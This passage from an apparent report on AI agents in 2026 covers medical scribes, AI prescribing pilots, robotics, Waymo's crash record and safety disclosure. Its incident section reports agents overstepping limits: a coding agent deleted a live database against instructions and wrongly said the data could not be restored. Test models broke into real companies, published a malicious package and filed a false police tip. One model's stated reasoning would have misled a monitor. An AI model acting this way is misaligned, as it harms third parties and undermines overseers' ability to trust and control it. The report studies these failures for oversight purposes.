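| Draft notes | An AI scribe that listens to a consultation | The clinician corrects and signs the note |
| Handle administration | The insurance-approval agent described earlier | Experts review uncertain cases, and the insurer decides |
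| Advise a clinician | AI Consult in Kenyan clinics | The clinician |
| Act on a patient's care | Doctronic's prescription renewals in Utah | A physician at first, and later the system |

AI scribes and AI Consult are assistants, because their output affects a patient only when a clinician acts on it. A mistake in an insurance request can delay treatment, but it doesn't directly change which drug the patient takes.

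### How much time AI scribes save

Randomised trials of AI scribes are rare. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review of the research, found only two among its 27 sources.

In one such trial, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac, Turner and colleagues randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians at a large academic health system to one of three groups for two months. One group could use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, another could use its rival Nabla, and the third worked as usual. Compared with the third group, physicians with Nabla cut their writing time per note by 9.5%, with a confidence interval from 1.8% to 17.2%. The 1.7% reduction with DAX was too small to distinguish from chance.

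Those figures cover all of the physicians' notes, but physicians with Nabla used it in only 29.5% of visits. If it made no difference to the other visits, the saving where they did use it was about

9.5 ÷ 0.295 = 32%.

*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found a similar saving of 28%, or 72.6 seconds per patient, across 10,336 emergency encounters. A physician who used the scribe for all 20 patients in an eight-hour shift would save about 24 minutes. But the study was not randomised, and physicians may have used the scribe more often for patients whose notes were easy to write.

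The time a digital scribe appears to save can be much smaller when its users are compared with physicians who don't have one. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* describes a study of 3,442 physicians who used a scribe. Their average time in notes fell by 30 seconds per patient, from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes. Among physicians without a scribe, it fell by 18 seconds, from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes. The scribe therefore accounts for perhaps 12 seconds per patient, or four minutes over 20 patients.

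Simulations show much larger savings in documentation time. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, documentation took 36.3% of a simulated visit without an AI scribe and 11.2% with one, a reduction of 69.1%, but the visits were not significantly shorter.

Emergency departments could already save this time with human scribes. The emergency-medicine review cites a human scribe programme at two departments that cut documentation time by 36%. AI scribes may be cheaper, but this evidence suggests that a clinic that used them daily and then lost them could go back to typing, or hire people, without much disruption.

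### An AI adviser in Nairobi

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi that provide primary and urgent care around the clock. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) explains that Penda's records system used to display reminders from decision trees for some common conditions. These rules could not cover the variety of problems clinicians saw, so Penda moved to language models. After an early version, Penda redesigned the tool, AI Consult, to step in at important decisions without showing clinicians too many alerts.

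AI Consult checks the clinician's entries in the background and gives a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician can ignore any signal, including a red one.

The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics and compared clinicians with and without AI Consult. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups.

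By the standards of the field, this is strong evidence for an adviser, because the study took place in working clinics and people outside them judged the care. But the reviewers worked from written records, so some of the improvement may come from better notes. Most primary care patients also recover whatever the clinician does, so a benefit to their health is hard to detect.

The result also doesn't show how the same model would perform alone, because the study measured it working with a clinician. A clinician who has examined the patient can reject bad advice.

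### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic's system is closer to acting on a patient's care. In January 2026, Utah agreed to let the company use AI to renew prescriptions and temporarily waived state rules. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes renewals as repetitive "administrative work". But the system has to check for new side effects, drug interactions and allergies, and judge whether the drug is still working. Much of the dispute over the pilot is about whether this work counts as administration or medicine.

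Doctronic's AI system in Utah can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company limited it to 191 common drugs, including psychiatric drugs and birth control. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances, and it must pass unclear or complicated cases to a physician.

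Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out three phases:

1. A physician approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy.
2. The system issues the renewal, and a clinician reviews it soon afterwards.
3. The system issues renewals, and clinicians check a random sample.

The patient's role barely changes, but the physician goes from approver (L4) to something close to observer (L5). In the second phase, the state's letter appears to require a review of every case, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will review a 10% sample.

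Seven months after the partnership began, the pilot was still in phase one. The agreement runs for 12 months from signing, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026), so it expires in January 2027 unless the state extends it.

#### What the first five months showed

In the results published in May, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. Physicians considered 31% of the AI's decisions not to renew "overly cautious".

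For every 1,000 requests, that works out as follows:

- The AI recommends 720 renewals.
- The first physician accepts about 655 of them and questions 65.
- The second physician accepts about 43 of those 65, which leaves 22 that neither accepted.
- The AI declines the other 280 requests, about 87 of them unnecessarily.

The 22 are not necessarily dangerous, since a physician may just have wanted another detail. But in phase three they would go to the pharmacy, and a 10% random sample would include only about two of them.

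Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz has said the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests, which could reduce the 87 unnecessary refusals. This would probably also let through some requests that the system was right to decline. The published agreement rates would then no longer describe the system in use.

These figures come from a small sample and from Doctronic's own physicians. The state has started an independent review. About three months into the pilot, the state said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents, though an outside security test had found possible weaknesses to deliberate abuse. It had no robust evidence of benefits yet because most of those measurements were scheduled for later phases.

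### What holds autonomy back

#### Licensing

Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, a law firm's analysis, explains that most state laws assume a licensed person issues each prescription. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived its own requirements and that the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled it won't intervene. A company that wants to use AI to renew prescriptions elsewhere needs a similar waiver or a new law, however good its model is.

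Licensing also gives doctors a formal way to object. In an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the state had made it, and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The state refused, mainly because a physician was reviewing every renewal. That is a good answer for phase one, but it stops applying once the system issues renewals before a physician reviews them. The state also said the system must prove safe before each new phase, but the strength of that safeguard depends on how much evidence the state demands.

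#### Liability

A patient harmed by a prescription renewal knows whom to sue if a physician approved it, but without that approval, responsibility could fall on the developer, a supervising doctor or someone else. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Mello says the courts haven't settled the question, mostly because no one has brought it before them. Doctronic has bought an AI malpractice policy, which may compensate patients but doesn't settle how a court would divide liability. A cautious hospital therefore has a reason to keep requiring a physician's signature on each decision, even if signing rarely changes the decision.

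#### Slow outcomes

Agreement between an AI and a physician is quick to measure, but harm from a renewal may take months to appear and may be too rare to show up in a small pilot.

If a system completes n renewals with no serious harm, the true rate of harm could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. For 1,000 renewals, that is 0.3%, because a system that harmed 0.3% of patients would have about a 5% chance of getting through all 1,000 without an incident:

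(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

A pilot would need about 30,000 renewals without a single case of serious harm to show that such harm happens less than once in 10,000 renewals. It would also need to follow up with the patients, because harm they didn't report would otherwise go uncounted.

#### Permission can move faster than evidence

The Utah Department of Commerce has expanded the programme with a second agreement, with Legion Health, for mental-health prescriptions, citing a shortage of providers in most counties. In October 2026 it added three more pilots, covering first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). All three could eventually run without human review, according to Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (2026).

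Nolla Health's system in the acne pilot can start a treatment, which the Doctronic agreement did not allow. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that it costs patients from $4.99 a month and, like Doctronic's, begins with physician review. Mello had warned of this sort of "scope creep", but also noted that most of Doctronic's drugs are low-risk. The results Utah published in May came from a phase in which physicians approved every renewal, so they are weak evidence about what happens without that approval.

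Delay also harms people who can't get an appointment. A patient who runs out of blood-pressure tablets may be worse off than one whose renewal an AI handled imperfectly. The state's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) on whether Doctronic should need access to patients' health records similarly compares the pilot with the information clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. That is a fairer standard than perfect care, but the pilot still has to measure whether its patients do as well as those whose prescriptions are renewed by clinicians.

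### A humanoid robot at Mercedes-Benz

Factory robots have welded and painted cars for decades, mostly by repeating fixed movements. Newer systems use AI models to interpret camera images and choose movements.

On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced such a model in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) and reported a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put each one in the right container. A separate model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time.

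Google did not disclose how long the trial lasted, how many attempts it included or how fast the line ran. The number of attempts strongly affects how precisely the success rate can be estimated. If the robot succeeded in 48 of 50 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be from 86% to over 99%. With 960 successes in 1,000, the range would be about 95% to 97%.

Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said the model improved markedly after a few weeks of extra training and lost only a little performance on the real line (宋, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, 2026). The small drop is encouraging, because robots often do worse outside the laboratory. But the 96% success rate was for one job, after extra training. In the tests listed in 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), Gemini Robotics 2.5 closed a toolbox lid 93% of the time (up from 0% for the previous model), took down a hanging mug 75%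 of the time (up from 29%) and swept rubbish into a dustpan 52% of the time (up from 0%).

Picking up varied objects is also harder than picking up brackets. Google's July model, running on an earlier Apollo set-up, picked objects up from a shelf 76.3% of the time, from a table 68.4% and from the floor 45.7%, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. The figures aren't directly comparable with the factory result, but they may help explain why companies start with one narrow job.

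### Language models at the controls

General-purpose language models can now control robots too. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis connected models to a simulated humanoid through the same kind of harness that coding agents use. These systems are agents in the sense used here because the model writes and runs the code that moves the robot.

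Each model got five practice attempts at each of ten tasks. It was then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and details, and could carry over only the notes and code it had written. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for GPT-6.2 Sol.

GPT-6.2 Astra's 61% average came from uneven results across tasks. It succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart from a conveyor, but in only 31 of the other 70 episodes, or 44%. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none of the laundry reached the washing machine. Soft, tangled clothes are difficult to grasp however well a model plans. A simulation can leave out problems a physical robot would face, such as worn parts or a slippery floor.

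Progress has been very fast. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks. The best system now succeeds at least 80% of the time on 43% of their tasks, up from 25% three months earlier and 17% a year before that. Language models now hold the top two places in its overall ranking, ahead of models built specifically for robots. Playground also finds that robots remain slow and that most tasks on real robots are unsolved. The company's business is evaluating robot models, so it benefits from interest in the field but has no obvious reason to exaggerate the failures.

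Any of these scores could be out of date within months. But they measure capability, and a factory also has to plan for what happens after each failure.

### Who handles the 40 failures

If a robot makes 1,000 picks in an eight-hour shift and the 96% success rate applies to each pick, 40 picks will fail, or one every 12 minutes on average. Someone or something has to recover from each failure.

The robot may be able to fix some failures itself, for example by picking up a bracket it has dropped. If a person has to do it and each recovery takes two minutes, the work adds up as follows:

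| Success rate per pick | Failures per shift | Recovery time per robot | Robots that would fill one person's shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 40 | 80 minutes | 6 |
| 99% | 10 | 20 minutes | 24 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 2 minutes | 240 |

A real worker could cover fewer robots than this, because failures at two machines sometimes coincide and people need breaks.

Whether the robot saves labour depends on what the person who handles its failures does between them. If a worker would take 20 seconds per pick, 1,000 picks would take 333 minutes by hand, compared with 80 minutes of recovery work with the robot. However, a factory with only one robot saves no labour if someone has to stand near it all shift. With six robots, one person might replace several workers, but that person's job would consist entirely of fixing the machines' mistakes.

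The calculation also assumes that someone notices each failure. A dropped bracket is obvious, but one in the wrong container may go unnoticed until a worker further down the line reaches for it, and the error then has to be fixed where a delay is most expensive. A camera or a scale under the container could catch many of these errors cheaply, much as automatic tests do for code.

The 96% may also describe whole jobs rather than single picks. If each job were a set of ten brackets and 96% of sets were correct, the robot would get about 99.6% of picks right. Without knowing whether the figure counts jobs or picks, nobody outside the project can tell whether the robot needs help every 12 minutes or every two hours.

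### Waymo's driverless record

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has a far longer record. Its cars use sensors and software designed for driving. They are not language-model agents and can't do other work, so their safety is very weak evidence about whether such an agent would be safe. But they do show how long it takes to get from a demonstration to a service, and what evidence that service can produce.

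Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Engineers place the cars at level 4 on the scale for automated driving, meaning the cars do all the driving within set limits. The five-level scale for agents is based on the user's role, and a passenger is closer to an L5 observer on that scale.

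| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

Over the full distance, the rate in the last row works out to about 182 crashes with a reported injury, compared with about 1,023 expected for human drivers. The figures include crashes that were the other driver's fault. Waymo's advantage is largest at intersections, with 15 injury crashes compared with an expected 404. It is much smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 compared with an expected 169.

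#### How the human benchmark works

Waymo has to estimate how often human drivers would have crashed on the journeys its cars make, because there are no matching human trips to compare them with. It starts with police-reported crashes and total miles driven in the same areas. It then narrows the data to passenger vehicles on the kinds of road where its cars operate, leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because busy streets have more crashes than quiet ones.

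Police also never hear about many minor crashes, while Waymo must tell federal regulators about every crash with an alleged injury. Waymo uses a government estimate that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported, and raises its benchmark for those crashes to match. It doesn't correct the benchmarks for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably makes Waymo look somewhat worse in those two comparisons.

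These choices affect the result but can't explain most of it. If only 68% of injury crashes reach the police, the benchmark before correcting for underreporting would be about 2.56 (3.77 × 0.68), and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

The comparison also depends on where the cars drive. Human drivers have an estimated 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's rates are 0.67 and 0.56. Waymo's reduction therefore looks much bigger in San Francisco, mostly because the human estimate is much higher there.

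Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because a human-driven car always has at least one person inside who could get hurt. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. If half of all Waymo's miles were empty, its injury crash rate, counting only miles with a passenger, would be about 1.34, or 64% below the benchmark. This adjustment is strict on Waymo, since people also drive alone to fetch someone. Even against the uncorrected benchmark of 2.56, the reduction would still be large, at 48%.

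Independent work supports the direction of the result. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an outside study of about 50 million miles that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) is peer-reviewed and covers 56.7 million miles, but several of its authors work for Waymo.

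Raw counts can also mislead in the other direction. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but its crash rate per mile fell (Enrico, 2026, *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*). Crash data also miss some harms, such as when a car stops in the road and blocks an ambulance without hitting anything.

### From demonstration to service

Google began its driverless-car project in 2009, and Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that Waymo's weekly rides grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025. By September 2026, Waymo was providing about 357,000 rides a week in California alone.

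Waymo's driverless mileage grew in the same way. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues counted 7.14 million miles by October 2023, and Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million by the end of March 2026. The cars then added about 50 million miles in three months.

Waymo's early record of 7.14 million miles was too short to show whether its cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers. At the current benchmark of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, human drivers would have had about 1.5 over that distance, and a fleet exactly as dangerous would have had roughly a one-in-five chance of having none. Ruling out that level of danger with 95% confidence takes about 14 million miles without a serious crash. Even now, Waymo has had only about three such crashes, too few to conclude much about deaths alone.

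A bracket-picking robot may not need a decade. It works in one building, it can stop when its confidence is low, and most of its mistakes only cause delays. Its developers can also start from a general model that already recognises objects and follows instructions, which Google did not have in 2009. Developers of a humanoid that works close to people, or of an AI that prescribes drugs, need a longer record because they have to rule out rarer and worse failures.

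Frequent model updates make such a record harder to build. At 100 renewals a day, a prescribing system would need 300 days to complete the 30,000 discussed above. Suppliers now release new models every few months, and each would need its own test. Waymo also changes its software, so its 271 million miles cover a series of versions. A clinic could keep the old model until the test ends, but its patients would miss any improvement in the meantime, and the evidence would apply to a model the supplier may soon retire.

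## Incident reports and audits of safety disclosure

Outsiders can compare Waymo's crashes with the miles its cars drive, but most of what the public knows about AI agent failures comes from users who complained and companies that searched their own records.

### Deleted data in ordinary use

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the software founders' community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted the app's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent reported that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback feature anyway and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would separate test databases from live ones.

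The second case is disputed. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour interruption at AWS in December 2025 by deleting and recreating the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed an employee's misconfigured access permissions and said that any tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. It also said the interruption affected only one cost-reporting service in one region. The two accounts may differ mainly about who was at fault, since an agent can delete only what its permissions allow. Amazon did add mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

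In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, reported that a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had deleted his company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. Car-rental firms use PocketOS to manage bookings, and some had no record of reservations for customers who were arriving to collect cars. Railway, which hosted the data, later recovered it and said it had added a delay before such deletions take effect.

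The PocketOS case nearly meets the fourth test of infrastructure, that failures spread to others, because the people waiting for cars had never chosen to use an agent. It falls short because the rental firms depended on the database, and nothing in the case suggests that they depended on the agent. An employee who deleted the same database by mistake would have caused the same trouble.

People notice a missing database quickly because it stops their work. An agent that altered only a few hundred records could do damage for much longer before anyone found out.

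### Models that entered real systems during tests

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records and reported three incidents among 141,006 test runs in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It disclosed a fourth in September.

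All four happened during "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the environment connected to the internet, although the instructions described it as a simulation with no internet access.

| Model | What it did | Known harm |
|---|---|---|
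| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems | Anthropic's preliminary view is that this case was no worse than the others |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one | It took credentials, reached several hundred rows of live data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious Python package on PyPI | Fifteen real systems ran the package, and the model entered a security company's database |
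| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It entered accounts unconnected with the test, then stopped |

The Mythos 5 incident shows how a failure can affect people with no connection to the agent or its users. The security company routinely installs new PyPI packages to scan them for malware, so its scanner ran this one and exposed the company's credentials. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour.

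#### How long the intrusions went unnoticed

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. It told the affected organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed anything.

The fourth incident, from January, took at least six months to find. Anthropic's first search relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff came across them in August while collecting records for METR, which has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

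Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access and had a Claude model review those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. That is reassuring, but one of Anthropic's newer monitors, which also relies on a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model repeatedly described the environment as simulated in its reasoning. A search that uses a model to judge other models could miss similar cases.

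Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that after the incidents, the company temporarily stopped some training as well as outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models.

A faulty connection can't explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet, and the model took unauthorised actions there. The Institute had not told the models to avoid the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The Institute also could not yet say how far the agent had treated the exercise as fictional.

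#### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models. The models had apparently mistaken real systems for part of the exercise, as their instructions implied. The company was also somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models it had studied, an internal research model, stopped once the evidence showed that its target was real.

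By September, Anthropic had tested that explanation by restarting Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model wrote more about possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. When Anthropic restarted the research model the same way, it usually continued its attack, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

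Anthropic now says the incidents happened partly because the models read evidence in ways that justified carrying on and pursued the task even when it could cause harm. It also says it drew overly strong conclusions from what the models wrote about their own beliefs. The first report described most of the damage correctly but was much less reliable about the cause.

These tests are limited evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use, because users don't normally instruct Claude to carry out a cyberattack and the models ran without the safeguards that protect released products. Anthropic found that the cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. The filters in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of them.

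### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, was taking a test that required it to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then perform them. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia's police collect tips about open homicide cases. The model filled in the form, indicating that it might have information about a murder, and submitted it.

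Police learned of the false tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after Claude submitted it, a delay that includes the time Anthropic took to find the submission and any time it took to report it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the department then found the tip in its records, marked as spam, and that nobody had forwarded it to an investigator.

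The direct harm therefore seems to have been small, though a more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or raised a family's hopes. Because the tip was labelled as spam, it did not reach investigators, but the police also had no reason to trace its source. Other organisations may have discarded similar messages without learning that an AI agent wrote them.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes models running commands on a server, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits on a web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less serious than the intrusions. It withholds the organisations' names, partly at their request, so outsiders can check that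 judgement only when an affected organisation speaks publicly, as the Philadelphia police did.

### Why incidents don't give a failure rate

One well-documented case proves that a failure can happen, and it can also show whom the failure affected and how long it went unnoticed. Working out how often such failures happen requires the total number of failures and the number of occasions on which one could have occurred. Nobody outside the companies has either number for agents in ordinary use.

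The same number of public incident reports can fit different failure rates. Suppose the public knows of 50 cases in which an agent deleted live data. If agents had done 10 million jobs in which they could have deleted data, and every failure became public, the failure rate would be one in 200,000. If they had done 100 million such jobs but only one failure in 100 became public, there would have been 5,000 failures, or one in 20,000 jobs.

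Anthropic's July review gives the total number of runs, so a rate can be calculated. The three incidents involved six runs, which means about one run in 23,500 led to a real intrusion. But that rate depends heavily on how often the test set-up gave a model both a connection to real systems and a reason to use it. When Anthropic simulated such a situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

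A model can have a low failure rate across all runs and a high one among runs with a faulty connection. If ten runs in 100,000 have a faulty connection and the model attacks a real system in eight of them, it fails in 0.008% of all runs and 80% of the faulty ones. If a later mistake gives 1,000 runs the same faulty connection, the model could cause 800 intrusions. A low failure rate in past records is therefore poor evidence of safety when people start using agents in new ways.

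Incident counts are also a poor way to compare companies. Anthropic has a long public list partly because it searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and published what it found. A company that never searches its records can truthfully report no known incidents.

### What developers disclose about safety

The 2025 AI Agent Index examined what developers tell the public about their agents. Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025, using only public information and corrections from the companies.

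Eight of the 45 fields concern safety. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* lists them as guardrails, sandboxing, risk evaluation, safety evaluations, third-party testing, benchmarks, rewards for people who report security flaws, and known incidents. Across the 30 agents, 135 of the 240 entries in these fields were empty.

| Type of agent | Number of agents | Empty safety fields | Share empty |
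|---|---|---|---|
| Business platforms for building agents | 13 | 69 of 104 | 66% |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 | 60% |
| Chat products with tools | 12 | 42 of 96 | 44% |

The university's press release gives slightly different shares, with browser agents at 64% and business platforms at 63%, so it is uncertain which of the two is higher. In both versions, their shares are well above that of chat products.

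Developers disclosed much more about other subjects. Safety fields make up less than a fifth of the 1,350 fields but more than half of the 227 that were empty.

Only four of the 30 agents had their own system card, a document that describes a system's risks and how the developer tested for them. They were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Other products may run on a model that has a card, but that card can't cover every tool and permission that another company later adds. A model harmless in a chat window could do damage with write access to a customer database. Staufer told the university that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by focusing on the underlying model.

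Staufer and colleagues found documented third-party testing for only three agents: Claude, ChatGPT and Codex. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, said an outside company had tested its Breeze agents by trying to break into them. But it published neither the method nor the results, so customers could not tell what the test covered.

Four agents that can act without supervision had no documented way for a user to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. Some business platforms offered only a switch that stops every agent at once. A company whose other agents answer customers or process orders might hesitate to use it when one agent does something suspicious.

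Agents can also be hard to recognise. Twenty-one of the 30 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI, and only seven had published, stable technical details that websites could use to identify them. Six looked to websites much like an ordinary Chrome browser. A website owner who can't reliably identify an agent may have to wait for its developer to say which visits came from it.

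Comet, a browser agent from the AI search company Perplexity, operated at a high level of autonomy (L4 to L5), but the Index found no disclosed safety evaluation of the agent itself. Security researchers had shown that Comet was open to prompt injection, in which text hidden on a web page acts as an instruction to the agent. Their finding doesn't show that criminals have used such an attack.

### What an empty field means

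The Index marks a field "None found" when researchers found no public information, and "None" when they confirmed that a safeguard was absent. This difference is easy to lose when the gaps are reported as a single total.

A developer may have safeguards it never describes in public. It may share test results only with customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, or leave out details that could help attackers. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, the researchers did no experimental testing, so they could not discover undocumented safeguards by trying to make an agent misbehave. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. They were also more likely to miss documents in languages other than English and Chinese.

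In Anthropic's usage records, 80% of tool calls appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, which also suggests that safeguards are more common than public documentation of them. But the two sources cover different agents, and having one safeguard is a much lower standard than filling in eight fields.

Publishing information about a safeguard doesn't prove that it works. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, but Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as that in the Mythos 5 incident. None of those checks included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated.

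The Index also found known incidents or security concerns for eight agents, including Claude Code. Moonshot AI's agent was not among them, but Moonshot had filled only one of its eight safety fields. A customer who chooses an agent for its cleaner public record could easily end up with one whose developer publishes less about safety.

The gaps still make it hard for buyers such as hospitals and banks to compare agents, because not all of them have the bargaining power to demand unpublished tests in private. The figures are nearly a year old, and some developers have probably published more since then.

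### Many agents, three model families

Nearly all the agents in the Index rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The main exceptions are from Chinese developers that use their own models. Although customers see 30 different products, this dependence on shared suppliers counts towards the second test of infrastructure.

Shared models also change how failures arrive. Suppose 30 agents each run on a separate model, and each model has a 1% chance of being down on a given day, independently of the others. On average 0.3 agents will be down per day, and the chance of ten or more failing together is less than one in a trillion. Now suppose the agents share three models, with ten agents on each. The average is still 0.3, but the chance that at least ten fail together is

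1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3%.

Each customer sees the same reliability as before, so no single company has much reason to worry about the change. But it matters to anyone who relies on several of these products at once or planned to use one as a backup for another.

Besides outages, Staufer lists price changes and "safety regressions" as ways a shared supplier can cause trouble. In a safety regression, a new version of a model behaves less safely than the last. This may be harder to deal with than an outage because the agents keep working, and each customer may blame its own settings.

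ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports that in June 2026 the US Department of Commerce barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, citing a risk that users could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the risk but withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. Every product built on those models suddenly lost access to them at the same time, regardless of its developer's own safety measures.

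The suspension is good evidence of a common point of failure but weak evidence that businesses depended on the models. The models had been public for only a few days, so few businesses could have arranged much work around them. Withdrawing a model that companies had used for a year would be a much harder test.

Customers can reduce the risk by keeping a second supplier ready. Nine of the 30 agents let users choose between models from different providers, while HubSpot Breeze supported only OpenAI's. Pan and colleagues' interviews showed that switching takes more than changing a setting. A second supplier also helps only if somebody notices the fault, and the organisations that Claude models broke into had not noticed the break-ins for months.

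## What the pace of deployment means for safety work

Agents can become more reliable with every release and still do more damage in total, because the total also depends on how much people use them. A simple formula separates the parts:

expected harmful actions = number of actions × error rate × share of errors not caught.

Suppose agents take a million actions in a month, get 1% of them wrong, and work under checks that catch 90% of the errors:

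1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 1,000 harmful actions.

A year later, a better model has halved the error rate, but use has grown tenfold:

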